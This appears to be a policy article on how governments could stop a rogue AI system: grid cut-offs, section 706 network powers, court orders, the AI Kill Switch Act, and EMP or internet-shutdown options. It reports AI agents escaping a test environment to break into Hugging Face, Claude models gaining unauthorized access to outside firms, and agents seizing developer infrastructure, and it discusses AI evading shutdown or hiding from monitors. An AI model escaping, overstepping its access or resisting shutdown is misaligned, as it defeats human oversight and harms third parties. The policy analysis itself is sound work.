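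If a utility cuts off a data center that has backup diesel generators, an AI system running there can continue until the fuel runs out, which might take 48 hours, or longer if trucks bring more. Police could block the trucks, or officials could enter the site and switch off the generators. But officials who can reach the generators can probably reach the servers too, so they would have little reason to cut the grid connection. Cutting off many data centers at once could also endanger the grid. In 2025, such a sudden fall in demand forced the grid operator in Virginia to act quickly.

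If an AI system had to be stopped by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law," Colgan and colleagues write. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the energy secretary has used to keep coal plants available, does not clearly cover cutting off a customer. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site and were not designed for software that could harm people thousands of miles away.

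Colgan and colleagues therefore think a forced shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts. This could be quick, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. A judge could also issue a warrant to seize the servers as evidence of a crime, much as judges have let the FBI delete hackers' programs from private machines. The warrant might be harder to get if the firm did not know what its agent was doing, because prosecutors would have to explain who had committed the crime.

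A judge's order that takes a few hours might stop an agent that depends on a particular building's hardware, but it would be useless against one that could move elsewhere in minutes. Colgan and colleagues accept this limit and analyze only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves.

An American utility that the federal government urgently asks to cut off a data center will also want to know who pays if the government is wrong. British and Australian laws protect companies from lawsuits when they obey certain emergency directions, but an American utility that acted on an official's informal request would have no comparable assurance.

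### Closing the network under section 706

Officials might instead try to isolate the data center from the internet. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is the closest thing American law has to an emergency power over networks.

The section originally dealt with radio. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress extended it to telephone and telegraph lines. The amendment lets the president order the closing of "any facility or station for wire communication."

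The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection," including the facilities and services incidental to sending them. Internet traffic travels through cables, so the definition fits it fairly well. But Congress was thinking of telephone companies in 1942, and courts have recently been reluctant to find very large powers in old or general wording, as the tariff ruling of February 2026 showed.

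In 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed a cybersecurity bill that opponents called an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president broader powers and that their bill would make him less likely to use them. Congress passed neither that bill nor a revised version in 2011, which stated that the president could not shut down the internet.

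The definition covers a data center less clearly than a cable, because it applies to transmission between the point where a message starts and the point where it arrives, and a server is often one of those points. A president would therefore have a better argument for closing the building's fiber connections than for closing the building itself. Closing the connections could be enough to isolate an agent, if officials found all of them.

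The conditions for using the two powers fit an AI emergency poorly. The president can use the radio power in any proclaimed national emergency, but data centers rely mainly on fiber. The wire power covers fiber but requires a war or threat of war, and a runaway commercial agent with no foreign government behind it is neither. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for forcing a network disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both." No president appears to have used section 706 to close any part of the internet.

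### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and moved to contain them, according to its August report on the incident.

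During that week, even an official with unlimited legal power to stop the agents would not have known where to send the order. OpenAI did not need an order once it understood what had happened. The incident is therefore a better argument for faster detection than for a power to compel a shutdown, although another company might be less willing to stop a valuable system.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside companies since April. An outside vendor had given the models internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

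The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure. If he is right, even a developer willing to obey a shutdown order could have trouble stopping a model on its own servers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

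The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's. Four kinds of event would count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
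- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last two are broad enough that the Secretary could act before anyone died. The response must be proportionate, so a minor incident might justify suspending one account but not shutting down the model.

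A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

| Action | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Department issues rules requiring a shutdown capability | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
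| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI system, so the maximum penalty would equal a year of that revenue after 25 days. The Secretary could impose a penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

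The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others, and the incident involved an unreleased model. Even if the bill had applied, its 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 3 August to report the attack, three weeks after the attack ended. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten the limit to seven days.

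The agent in the leased data center could fall outside the bill as well. The mid-sized firm running it probably earns less than $500 million a year from AI. The developer may be large enough, but it has no means of stopping the agent. A company that only rents out space or supplies electricity would not receive orders under the bill. The Secretary could close some of these gaps through the bill's required annual updates to the definitions of the companies and technology it covers.

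Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies only partly to this bill, which would require companies to build the means to stop their models before an emergency occurs. The bill would do less to help officials stop a copy that the company no longer controls.

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917. It was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

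### Arguments over a built-in switch

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models," as quoted in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Rep. Moran, who introduced the bill with Lieu, describes it as stewardship, by which he means that people keep the ability to control the technology they build, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement from Lieu's office, emphasizes that companies could slow or suspend a system as well as shut it down.

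The case for a shutdown order is strongest for a hosted model that its developer still controls. The company can act within minutes, and a clear legal order removes any doubt about whether it should. The bill would also preserve records that investigators need and that a hurried shutdown might destroy.

One objection is that a hacker who gained control of the switch could cut off every hospital and port that relied on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it sets no security standard for the switch. It reduces the danger by leaving each company in control of its own switch, so hackers could not shut down every AI company by breaking into one government office. Companies that host models can already turn them off, so the bill would mostly formalize an existing weakness.

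An administration might also use the power against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes that worry reasonable, since a judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Under the bill, a company could go to court only after receiving an order, and it could lose many of its customers if it were offline for a week. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within a day or two would limit the damage without delaying the shutdown.

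DW raises two further doubts: the bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and models may one day be able to bypass a switch. The penalties answer the first doubt fairly well. The second is harder to answer, because a company could test its switch many times on a cooperative model without learning whether it would work on one that resisted.

The bill also leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In an interview republished by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu called them a difficult problem because the company cannot fix a model once people have downloaded it. A shutdown order to the developer would not affect copies already downloaded.

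### Electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown

If an AI system had spread around the world, a government might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined three of them in a preliminary paper from November 2025: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools used against the rogue system. He found that they could cause severe collateral damage and might not work.

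The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground, which can damage electronics across a very large area. It could damage the computers that control a city's water as well as the servers running the AI, and a rival nuclear power might mistake the explosion for the start of an attack. Copies of the AI outside the affected area, or on equipment that survived, could keep running.

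A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but no single authority could order it. Thousands of companies and governments run the networks that make up the internet, and some would refuse. While it lasted, people would lose payments, deliveries and many emergency communications, including some that officials would need to coordinate the response. A copy of the AI system on a disconnected computer could also survive the shutdown and reconnect afterward.

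Specialized AI tools might find and remove the rogue system, or compete with it for computing power. If they worked, they would be the least harmful option. But the tools would have to enter other people's computers in many countries without permission, and their makers would need to be sure they could stop the tools too.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing now in resilience that limits what an AI system could attack. For example, a waterworks that crews can run by hand would keep supplying water even if no one could stop the AI.
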